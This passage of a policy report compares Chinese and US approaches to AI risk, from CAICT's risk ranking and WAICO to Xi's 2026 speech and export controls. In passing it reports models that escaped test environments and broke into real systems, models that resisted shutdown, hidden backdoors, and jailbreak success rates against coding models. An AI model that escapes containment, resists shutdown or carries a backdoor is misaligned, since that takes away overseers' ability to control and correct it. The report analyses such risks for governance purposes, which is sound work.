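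As of June 2025, the network mainly represented China in talks with foreign safety institutes and advised the government. It did not test models itself, though members such as the Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did. It could not require a company to hand over a model or to delay a release. Its leaders say it has the government's support, a claim Singer and colleagues find credible, but its exact official status is unclear.

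With this structure, the government does not have to choose one institute over its rivals, and bodies with other priorities also have a voice. CCID, an institute under the industry ministry, is a surprising member because it has little background in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent the interests of industrial development.

They see CnAISDA as a victory for the scientists who had warned of catastrophic risks for years, and think a speech by Xi may already reflect the group's influence. But they also suspect that the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Both can be true, because even an official who only wants China represented at foreign meetings has to send someone, and the people best qualified to go are those who worry about loss of control.

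### The case for treating loss of control as a lower priority

The clearest dissent comes from inside the same network. In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report that ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the results:

| Risk | CAICT's reasoning | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and likely harms that current systems already cause | High severity, high likelihood | High |
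| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low severity, high likelihood, mature technology | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in human-level AI | Very high severity, low likelihood in the near term, immature technology | Medium to low |
| Uses still at the trial stage, or with limited effects | Limited threat so far | Low |

This ranking puts a chatbot that leaks customers' data ahead of an AI system that escapes human control. That order is defensible for an institute that has to advise ministries on what to do next year, because ministries can fix a data leak now but have no proven way to control a system that does not exist. CAICT also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

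The third variable is the weak point because, if a technology's immaturity lowers the priority of its risks, regulators will always prepare late for the dangers that grow fastest. The scientists argue for setting limits early, because a limit is easiest to agree on and enforce before anyone has the capability. CAICT's estimate of likelihood also soon became outdated. Less than a year later, TC260 was describing models that had escaped from test environments and broken into real systems.

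CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI for misuse risk, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get past their safeguards, and 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

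These numbers support the London signatories' fear of attackers with little skill. They also show how much Chinese developers could improve with methods they already know, such as training models to refuse more reliably. But working attack code is only one part of a successful attack, and the tests don't show how many of these programs would get through a company's defences.

CAICT's report does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks. Other Chinese scholars do write about them. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, warns that people could strip the safeguards from a model and use it to reconstruct dangerous biological materials. Xiao points out that no binding treaty covers AI specifically and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding way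 to verify compliance.

The Chinese experts who consider runaway agents unrealistic go further than CAICT. But if they are right that limiting an agent's access and resources can contain it, they have good reason to support rules that require developers to set those limits.

The legal scholar Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of one of the scholars' proposed AI laws, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to CAICT's. He wants the State Council to have the power to suspend dangerous AI projects under strict conditions.

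### A UN-centred system for warnings and emergencies

The World Internet Conference's expert committee has proposed an international version of such an emergency brake. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the committee's report of late 2025. About 40 experts contributed, including people from Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab. Zeng, Wang and colleagues argue that no country can contain cross-border risks alone and that the United Nations should be at the centre of a global system.

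Under the proposal, countries would first agree on which uncontrollable risks could threaten human survival, and would jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive areas of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and missile technology. They would then share testing tools and platforms so that they could warn each other early. If somebody identified a catastrophic risk, emergency protocols would allow dangerous experiments to be suspended and a model's deployment to be halted.

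Only a small group of countries takes part in today's cross-border safety tests, and a UN system would include many more. It would also suit Chinese diplomacy, which generally prefers the UN to smaller forums. The text includes a familiar complaint about countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades".

The hardest problem with the emergency protocols is who could order a halt. If the Security Council had to decide, China and the United States could each veto a measure against their own companies. A technical body could act faster, but neither government is likely to let foreign experts shut down its best model. An agreement to warn each other would be much easier to reach and would still be useful, because each country could act on the warning under its own laws.

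Part of the evidence for urgency is weak. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report about 400 recorded AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, using a database from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The committee's next report, in November 2026, uses the same database but gives a figure of about 2,700 for 2024. It also warns that the database draws on media coverage and that changes in how it collects reports affect the totals. The trend is probably upward in both cases, but the totals reflect news coverage as much as AI itself.

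The 2026 report is also more careful about catastrophe. It treats fraud, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing problems, and describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as poorly understood. Unlike CAICT, it does not treat uncertainty as a reason for less precaution. Where harm could be widespread and irreversible, it calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. It also recommends caution in research that could lead to superintelligence until there is adequate evidence that people can control it. It leaves out military uses, which the state security minister counts among the main risks.

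They also used 22 indicators to check how prepared 24 countries were. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This is a serious gap for the 2025 plan, because an international warning system can only pass on what national authorities have heard about.

The committee has a route to China's main AI regulator, the CAC, because the CAC is the organiser. The committee had less success with politicians when it presented its plan in 2025. The official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions contained very little about AI and nothing about AI safety.

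## The leadership's position: human control under global rules

Xi Jinping spoke about AI safety when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that he had never attended the conference in person before. The introduction to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, treats his decision to give the keynote as further evidence of the government's focus on AI.

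Xi (2026) offered four "observations" in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. He said all countries should develop AI openly, keep it under control, protect cultural diversity and build a system of global rules together.

Xi proposed the guardrails in the second observation. Xi wants AI to be a "trusted tool for humanity" and said countries should build up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control". Xi returned to this danger at the end of the speech, saying that the faster the technology develops, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control.

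Chinese leaders had already called for monitoring, warnings and emergency response at home in 2025, and in Shanghai Xi recommended these measures to the rest of the world. Two months later TC260 included them in the fifth principle of its Framework. TC260 also seems to have influenced the leadership, since Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" resembles two of the risk classes TC260 was already using.

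Xi did not explain how such a system would work between countries. Suppose a Chinese company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into computers in Brazil. The two governments would need to have already agreed rules on how quickly the Brazilian authorities must be told, whether the company must hand over its logs, and who can order it to shut the agent down. Each of these rules could force a government to reveal an embarrassing failure, so it is much easier to agree on the general idea than on the rules.

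In Chinese, Xi said that China gives development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重). In the official English translation, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which a foreign reader could mistake for a policy of safety first. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and did not suggest slowing it down.

### The four "questions of the times"

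Xi introduced these proposals with four questions that humanity must answer. A fairly literal translation from the Chinese would be:

1. When machines begin to think, how should people live with them?
2. When algorithms take part in decisions, how can people guarantee *anquan*?
3. When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
4. When the gap keeps widening, how can the benefits reach everyone?

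Xi seems to answer the first question with the phrase "trusted tool", meaning that machines may think but people stay in charge. In the second question, the official English version translates *anquan* as "security". The word's wider meaning, which includes safety, probably fits better, because an algorithm that helps make decisions can cause harm through an error in a hospital as well as through an attack on a power grid. The third question is about the speed of rule-making. The fourth is about rich and poor countries, and most of Xi's concrete promises address it.

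Party media soon took up the questions. By 24 July the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* had published the third part of a series on them, Wang Meihua's *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* (2026). A column beside the article raises the reasonable concern that students let AI do their thinking, but this has little to do with runaway agents. The questions are so general that a writer or a ministry can quote them without committing to any particular rule.

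### What the speech builds on

Chinese diplomats had used similar language for three years. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that regulation must keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He called for warning systems, for testing throughout an AI system's life, and for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". TC260's reports of models that resist shutdown suggest that such a button would be hard to build.

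MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Zhang's remarks and similar statements. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that warns of human extinction from superintelligence. It chose the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its memo is a good record of what officials have said but a one-sided guide to Chinese policy. The memo also shows that scientists go much further in their warnings than diplomats. Zeng Yi, for example, told a Security Council briefing in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term.

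Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative that October, and the Foreign Ministry published the text. In it, China supported talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. It also encouraged using AI to prevent AI risks, an idea that later entered China's revised Cybersecurity Law. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

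The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, at that year's conference in Shanghai. The plan, as published in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as an "international public good". MIRI notes that China used the plan to renew its call for a "widely recognized safety governance framework". Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that countries should form a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. Xi repeated this almost word for word a year later, still without saying what the framework should prohibit.

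These documents do not bind other countries. The clearest diplomatic success Xi could cite from before 2026 was a resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus. Consensus is easier to reach on training and technology than on limits for dangerous models.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also used the 2025 conference to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as its tentative seat, according to Geopolitechs (2025). On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*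 adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries signed on 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. That makes at least 36 signatories. Those named so far include large countries with independent foreign policies, such as Brazil and Indonesia, but no member of the G7 group of rich democracies. China is the only named signatory that builds models close to the frontier.

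Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation, so it is legally separate from both the UN and the Chinese government. China says WAICO's purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance. With that purpose, it can hold meetings, train officials and propose standards. It could inspect a laboratory or stop a release only if its members granted it much stronger powers, and most members have no frontier laboratory.

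Xi called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development" one day after the founders signed. The next step was to sign up more members. A November essay in *Qiushi* called for WAICO to play an important part in aligning countries' rules and standards, but did not mention anything it had done so far.

Xi's promises of aid are more concrete, though none of them restrains an advanced model. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars. It will also set up centres for AI applications with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and bring an AI weather-warning system called MAZU to 30 countries. The courses amount to 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each of some 130 developing countries. MAZU may do more good, since timely storm warnings can save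 lives whether or not governments agree on AI rules.

### An "intelligence explosion" in the Party's theory journal

*Qiushi* published the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* on 16 November 2026 under the name Qing Yuan, probably a pen name. Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival, in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发). The term usually refers to the very rapid progress that recursive self-improvement could cause.

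This warning is part of an argument that countries cannot regulate AI alone. One reason is that the technology keeps changing. Qing Yuan believes that advanced agents already show signs of continual self-evolution and that traditional assessments cannot predict the limits of their abilities. Another reason is that the dangers cross borders. Qing Yuan cites examples such as faked recordings of politicians and automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026. The essay doesn't name the cities or the attackers, so the attacks are hard to verify.

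Survival takes up only one sentence. Qing Yuan spends far more time on inequality between countries, slow negotiations and overlapping forums, and on "individual countries" that impose export controls. The essay proposes four remedies:

- Countries should develop and share tools that identify risks, trace software flaws and detect deepfakes.
- Rules should be flexible and let each country choose its own model of regulation, while keeping AI under human control and within red lines that nobody may cross.
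- Developing countries should get computing power, training and simple applications, and all sides should hold long-term talks on issues such as autonomous weapons.
- Cooperation should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

According to Qing Yuan, flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and conflicting national reporting rules delayed the response. Governments could cooperate on this problem by agreeing on a common form and deadline for reporting flaws, without first settling whether superintelligence is possible.

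The remedies are a weak answer to the warning about survival, though. If models are already slipping out of human control, joint disaster relief will do little to contain them. Qing Yuan does not specify the red lines and admits that countries disagree about where ethical red lines should lie. The essay also does not call for slower development. Qing Yuan would reply that full agreement is out of reach while great powers distrust one another, so they have to start where they can.

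#### How much authority the essay has

Qing Yuan presents the essay as an application of Xi's Shanghai speech, and *Qiushi*'s website reran the part with the survival warning on 27 November, so the editors evidently stood by it. But Xi spoke only of preventing loss of control. Qing Yuan added the points about an intelligence explosion and the threat to human survival, and no Chinese leader has to act on them.

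The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) collected reactions from inside and outside China in *Trump on superintelligence*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". That reading is possible, because Chinese leaders also speak of AI's "explosive growth" when they only mean that the technology is booming. The stronger reading seems better here, since Qing Yuan immediately goes on to discuss diverging goals and human survival.

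The essay's tone is also quite different from Beijing's two months earlier. In September, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley about AI destroying humanity, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). She thought Beijing was more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart. Perhaps Chinese officials disliked the source of the American warnings as much as their content. Qing Yuan still shares the official confidence, and ends by urging humanity to master the "fine horse" of AI.

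Chinese companies seem less worried. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (Z.AI) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If the leadership shared Qing Yuan's fear, it could start with these companies, which are under its jurisdiction.

### The white paper on AI and dual-use chemicals

Qing Yuan does not discuss chemical or biological weapons. An arms control white paper that the State Council Information Office published on 27 November 2025 does, but it connects AI only with chemicals. It describes the risks from AI combined with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". These chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so a pesticide factory and a maker of nerve gas may want the same substance. The concern is that AI could give the maker of nerve gas knowledge that used to require a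 trained chemist.

According to *AI Safety in China #24*, this appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that risk. The nuclear, biological and cyber sections do not mention dangers from AI, although TC260 had covered all three dangers two months earlier. The newsletter suggests that China may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that it had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The omission is therefore weak evidence that the government considers biological misuse less serious.

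The white paper also calls for human control of weapons and for measures to limit the proliferation risks of AI. The government has an advantage on chemicals that it lacks in other areas, because the OPCW already has a treaty, inspectors and nearly every country as a member. A specific rule on AI and chemicals would probably make more progress there than in a new organisation.

### Is the programme mainly a bid for influence?

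A critic could see this position as an attempt to win over developing countries and end American technology controls. Vaid describes the Shanghai speech as AI diplomacy to challenge US dominance, and DigiChina calls the conference a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development.

Critics can make good use of the speech. After calling for human control, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) connects this with American curbs on sharing technology. Xi presented the complaint as a matter of safety, as TC260 does with export controls, although he could have presented it as a matter of openness.

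China also has a commercial interest, since officials who learn about AI in Chinese courses may well buy Chinese services later. Xinhua's *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (2026) presents open Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen as a benefit to developing countries, and reports that Western companies including Siemens and Airbnb are turning to Chinese models.

The pursuit of influence doesn't fully explain this position, though. A science ministry committee called for AI to be "always under human control" in 2021, about a year before the United States banned exports of high-end Nvidia chips to China. TC260 also warns of loss of control in a text written mainly for domestic readers, which it would have little reason to do if the warning were only for diplomatic purposes.

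The leadership may sincerely want global rules, but it has not yet offered to give up much for them. The programme's courses and centres cost some money. A larger role for the UN would require little sacrifice, because China has a veto in the Security Council. Nothing that Xi proposed in Shanghai would clearly delay a Chinese model, limit its computing power or let foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory.

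Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, described developing countries' worries about AI in The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026). Some African countries are still building power supplies and internet connections, but already feel pressure to join an AI race they cannot afford. Many countries fear a new technological dependence.

Miailhe did not limit this fear to American technology. An open-weight Chinese model should reduce the fear, because a country with a copy can keep using the model whatever Beijing decides. An application centre that relies on Chinese staff, equipment and updates could increase it. Miailhe also wants the race to slow down so that countries have time to decide how to share the benefits, whereas Xi mainly offers to help them take part.

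### Who may make the rules?

The Chinese reply to such criticism is that rules made by a few rich states lack legitimacy. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a small number of developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Most developing countries therefore have little say in which problems negotiators discuss or how they write the standards, and must adapt to the result. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of making this worse by bypassing the UN to form small clubs that impose a single set of values.

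The case for wider participation is practical as well as moral. A government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it, and criminals need only one country that doesn't enforce it. The demand for wider participation also comes from outside China. Xinhua reports that Guterres called for global governance of AI at the first UN dialogue on the subject, in Geneva in July 2026, and that participants from many countries stressed the need to narrow the digital divide.

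Asia Times (2026) reports the columnist Chen Xia putting the Chinese case more bluntly, saying that Washington wants rules that lock other nations into permanent disadvantage, while China only wants a fairer voice. The claim about China is hard to accept, because China is one of the two leading AI powers and the new organisation it proposed is based in Shanghai. If strong states should not write the rules for everyone else, that applies to China too. Qing Yuan's contrast between a few developed countries and the rest hides this, because China counts itself among the developing ones.

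A rule can also be legitimate but ineffective. American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models, so a treaty that 150 countries signed without the United States would leave out many of the systems that worry Chinese officials most. Talks among more countries are also slower. Qing Yuan complains that a single global standard can take years to negotiate, but also wants every country to keep its own approach to regulation, which would make common limits harder to agree on.

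China has not always insisted on starting at the UN. In November 2023 it joined the United States in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. A small group could follow that example, agree on tests for dangerous models and invite other countries to join later. Those countries would face rules they had not helped to write, so China could hardly support such a group unless later members had a real chance to change the rules.

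## US government concerns, compared risk by risk

US officials share several of China's fears about advanced AI, but they usually begin with the danger that China could take the lead. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has the heading "Winning the Race" and opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In Shanghai, Xi did not propose slowing down either, so both governments are trying to make AI safer while building it as fast as they can.

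### Why the White House sees a lead as protection

No single document contains the whole American argument, but official statements supply most of its parts:

1. AI will shape the balance of military and economic power.
2. Rivals will build powerful models whatever the United States does.
3. The country with the best models learns of new dangers first and has time to prepare for them.
4. If the United States slowed down, a rival would gain that time.

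Trump makes the first point in the plan. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) supports the second, describing China as the most capable competitor and saying it aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a point similar to the third in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

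The third step depends on how long the lead lasts. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this report and notes that Mythos was only five months old. Five months may be enough for a bank to fix its software, but not for a power company that installs updates slowly.

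The plan also warns that the most powerful models may soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of CBRN weapons, and it calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, to test for these risks. The government's summary, *AI Action Plan*, groups such tests and investment in biosecurity with tighter export controls and an effort to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. That effort is hard to reconcile with Xi's hopes for the UN and WAICO.

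In April 2026 the White House devoted a memo to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Its main guardrail for American companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six of them signed on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its official name for all AI, so the accord's title does not refer only to AI beyond human ability. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

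Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If the audits are independent, Basu's summary is a little harsh. The Accord is still closer to the voluntary convention that Chinese companies published for AI agents in November than to a law.

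### Differences within the US government

The intelligence agencies give AI less space than the White House does. Tulsi Gabbard presented their annual threat assessment to the Senate in March (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). The agencies' top concerns for the American homeland are organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction. AI gets about a page in a separate chapter on technology, and much of that page concerns its benefits to armies, analysts and the economy. The headline of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) therefore slightly overstates AI's place in the assessment.

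The Commerce Department works mainly through export controls. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one in a foreign data centre. A new rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tries to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS believes that chips are reaching China through these countries. Companies with an American parent can qualify for an exception.

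Indonesia and Brazil had signed WAICO's founding agreement in July. Nothing suggests BIS chose them for that reason, but Indonesian and Brazilian officials may well find Xi's complaints about technology controls more persuasive now. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

BIS (2026) says in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A department seldom says so openly that others wrote its regulation. Bessent had earlier spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, but played them down after the summit. The administration still lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, under licence. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was building its own supply.

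In Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between making deals with China over technology and strictly enforcing the controls. They expect something in between. A Chinese official trying to work out what Washington wants therefore has to follow an argument inside the administration as well as its published rules.

Congress gets some of its advice from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which it created in 2000 and which can recommend laws but not pass them. The commission published its latest report on 18 November 2026, making 30 recommendations and marking ten as key. They concentrate on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on how China turns data into "assets and ammunition" and another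 on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights.

The commission's researchers also doubt that chip controls are enough. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models need less computing power to be useful, so Chinese factories can use them without the best chips. The factories then produce data that nobody else has, which developers can use to improve industrial AI. Controls aimed at training large models would do little to interrupt this process. If the researchers are right, China would gain an advantage in manufacturing even with perfect enforcement of Commerce's November rule.

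### Chinese models as a risk in themselves

The House of Representatives has made the most complete American case against Chinese models. Its Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened a joint investigation in April 2026 and reported in November. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. They also received classified briefings. They found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

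The chairmen compare Chinese AI models with Huawei's network equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned against the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI could be harder to remove. For example, a software company could download a Chinese model, retrain it on medical records, rename it and build it into a scheduling program. A hospital that buys the program may never learn where the model came from, and an official may be unable to find out how many hospitals depend on it.

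The comparison works better for dependence than for spying. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computers, so its Chinese developer receives the data only if the user connects to the developer's online service. A model could still contain a hidden weakness or behave differently in certain situations, and the committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss this. TC260 also lists backdoors as a risk, and it would probably give the same advice to a Chinese hospital using a foreign model.

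*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the broader argument that the Party can use any Chinese company as an instrument of the state. It cites the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Remler, a former State Department adviser, adds that models can spread security flaws and the Party's ideology abroad even if nobody in Beijing orders it. Because these objections are to Chinese origin itself, no safeguard that a Chinese developer adopts could fully answer them.

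To address these risks, the committees want a competitive American open-weight alternative, ways to find out which models companies are running, more sharing of threat information, penalties for illicit copying, and common rules with allies. CNAS's Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release.

### The six risks side by side

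The table pairs one Chinese official document with one American document for each risk. The last column shows in brief whether officials in the two countries fear the same event.

| Risk | Chinese document | US document | Same event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Chen Yixin's article (September 2026) | House Homeland Security Committee, joint report (November 2026) | Yes, and each fears it from the other |
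| CBRN misuse | TC260's Framework 2.0 (2025) | The White House, Action Plan (2025) | Yes, mainly from terrorists and other small groups |
| Loss of control | TC260's Framework 3.0 (2026) | U.S. Intelligence Community, threat assessment (2026) | Partly. The Chinese text is much more specific |
| Political content | National standard for generative AI (2025) | The White House, Action Plan (2025) | No, nearly opposite events |
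| Supply chains | TC260's Framework 3.0 (2026) | House Homeland Security Committee, joint report (November 2026) | No, but both fear dependence on the other |
| Theft of technology | Chen Yixin's article (September 2026) | White House memo on distillation (April 2026) | No, but the same chatbots are involved |

These documents differ in authority. Chen runs an intelligence service, whereas the House committees need a law to make an agency act. The pairs are better evidence of what officials worry about than of what either government will do.

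### Cyberattack: the same fear from both directions

Chen and the House committees both cite Claude Mythos. Chen cites it as an American system that could threaten Chinese infrastructure, and the committees use it to show how dangerous Zhipu's model has become. If both are right, the two models have similar abilities, and each country now faces a foreign model that can find a way into a power company's network.

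American spy agencies had described the underlying threat before Mythos appeared. They call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to US government, company and infrastructure networks. They also say that hostile hackers can "pre-position" by getting into a network in advance and waiting until an attack would be useful. Chen has almost the same concern about electricity and transport, with the countries reversed. The American list of attackers is longer and includes Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs.

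Neither side has shown that the other government used one of these models for a major attack on infrastructure. The House committees cite an attack in South Korea that breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that Chinese models help attackers, but it doesn't show that Beijing was involved, just as Anthropic's report about Chinese-speaking users of Claude did not implicate Washington.

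Such cases bring the two positions closer together than officials make them sound. Banks in Shanghai and Chicago have much the same interest in stopping a criminal who has a capable model, wherever the model comes from. The two sides still differ on access. Chen objects that American companies choose who may use their best hacking models, and the House committees are concerned that Chinese companies let everyone use theirs.

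### CBRN misuse: the closest match

The US and Chinese governments have similar concerns about weapons of mass destruction. The Action Plan warns that frontier models could help malicious users build these weapons, and TC260's Framework describes a similar risk from terrorists. A terrorist in either country could use a model from the other, so each government also has an interest in how well the other country's companies guard their models.

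The proposed safeguards are different but complementary. TC260 recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training sets. The White House wants developers' models tested for dangerous abilities, and wants laboratories doing federally funded research to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. If a training-data filter failed and a model gave someone the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, that person would still need the DNA, and a supplier that checked the order could refuse to make it.

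The two countries agree less about the risk from states. American intelligence agencies say that competition between governments drives the expansion of these weapons and that AI might help design weapons. CNAS's Remler groups concern about biological weapons with the ways Chinese AI could strengthen China's military. China's 2025 arms control white paper treats chemicals mainly as a proliferation problem, which is easier to discuss with other countries. Talks could make progress on the threat from terrorists while both sides continued to distrust each other's military laboratories.

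This is probably the easiest risk for the two countries to share a rule on, because neither gains economically from a public chatbot that can explain how to make nerve gas. Sharing the tests is harder, because a good test contains the dangerous questions and some idea of the correct answers. Experts would have to decide how much they could safely show one another.

### Loss of control: similar words, unequal detail

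American intelligence agencies say it is essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". Xi's phrase, "always under human control", is very similar, but the two statements come from rather different discussions.

The American sentence appears in a general introduction to AI. The agencies return to the subject when they discuss targeting, weapons and intelligence analysis, where they say that careful engineering must reduce the risk of "AI autonomy" before AI is widely used. Unlike TC260, they describe no cases of a model escaping its limits.

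Part of this difference comes from timing. The American assessment uses information available up to 14 March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, while TC260 wrote version 3.0 after such incidents. The two texts do not show that American officials have ignored the problem, and the 2025 Action Plan had already called for research into how models work and how people can control them. But among the published texts, the Chinese one would be more useful to an engineer deciding what to test for.

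"Control" also has a political meaning in both countries. When Chinese leaders call for AI to be controllable, they have often meant that China should not depend on foreign technology. Remler reads the Chinese rules as a way to keep AI under the Party's supervision. The American phrase "how AI is used" covers human decisions as well as AI acting outside human control, and the administration clearly wants Americans to lead in the technology. These political meanings matter a great deal when negotiators discuss who may inspect a laboratory, but little when an agent ignores a shutdown command, because any government would want it to stop.

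The clearest contrast concerns recursive self-improvement. TC260 treats early signs of it as a reason for vigilance, while Rhodium's analysts consider it central to the American debate about technology controls. If AI can speed up its own development, a country with more computing power might turn a small lead into a very large one, which can be a reason to deny chips to a rival. Both vigilance and chip controls can be sensible, but a government that expects to lose the race is unlikely to see the controls as a safety measure.

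### Political content: one answer, two opposite risks

The two positions differ most on political content. According to Remler's summary, Chinese rules from 2022 and 2023 require public AI services to reflect "socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that subverts state power. Developers must also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. The 2025 national standard sets out tests for these requirements.

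The Action Plan calls for nearly the reverse of Chinese reviews, which check whether a model says too much. It asks the Commerce Department to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

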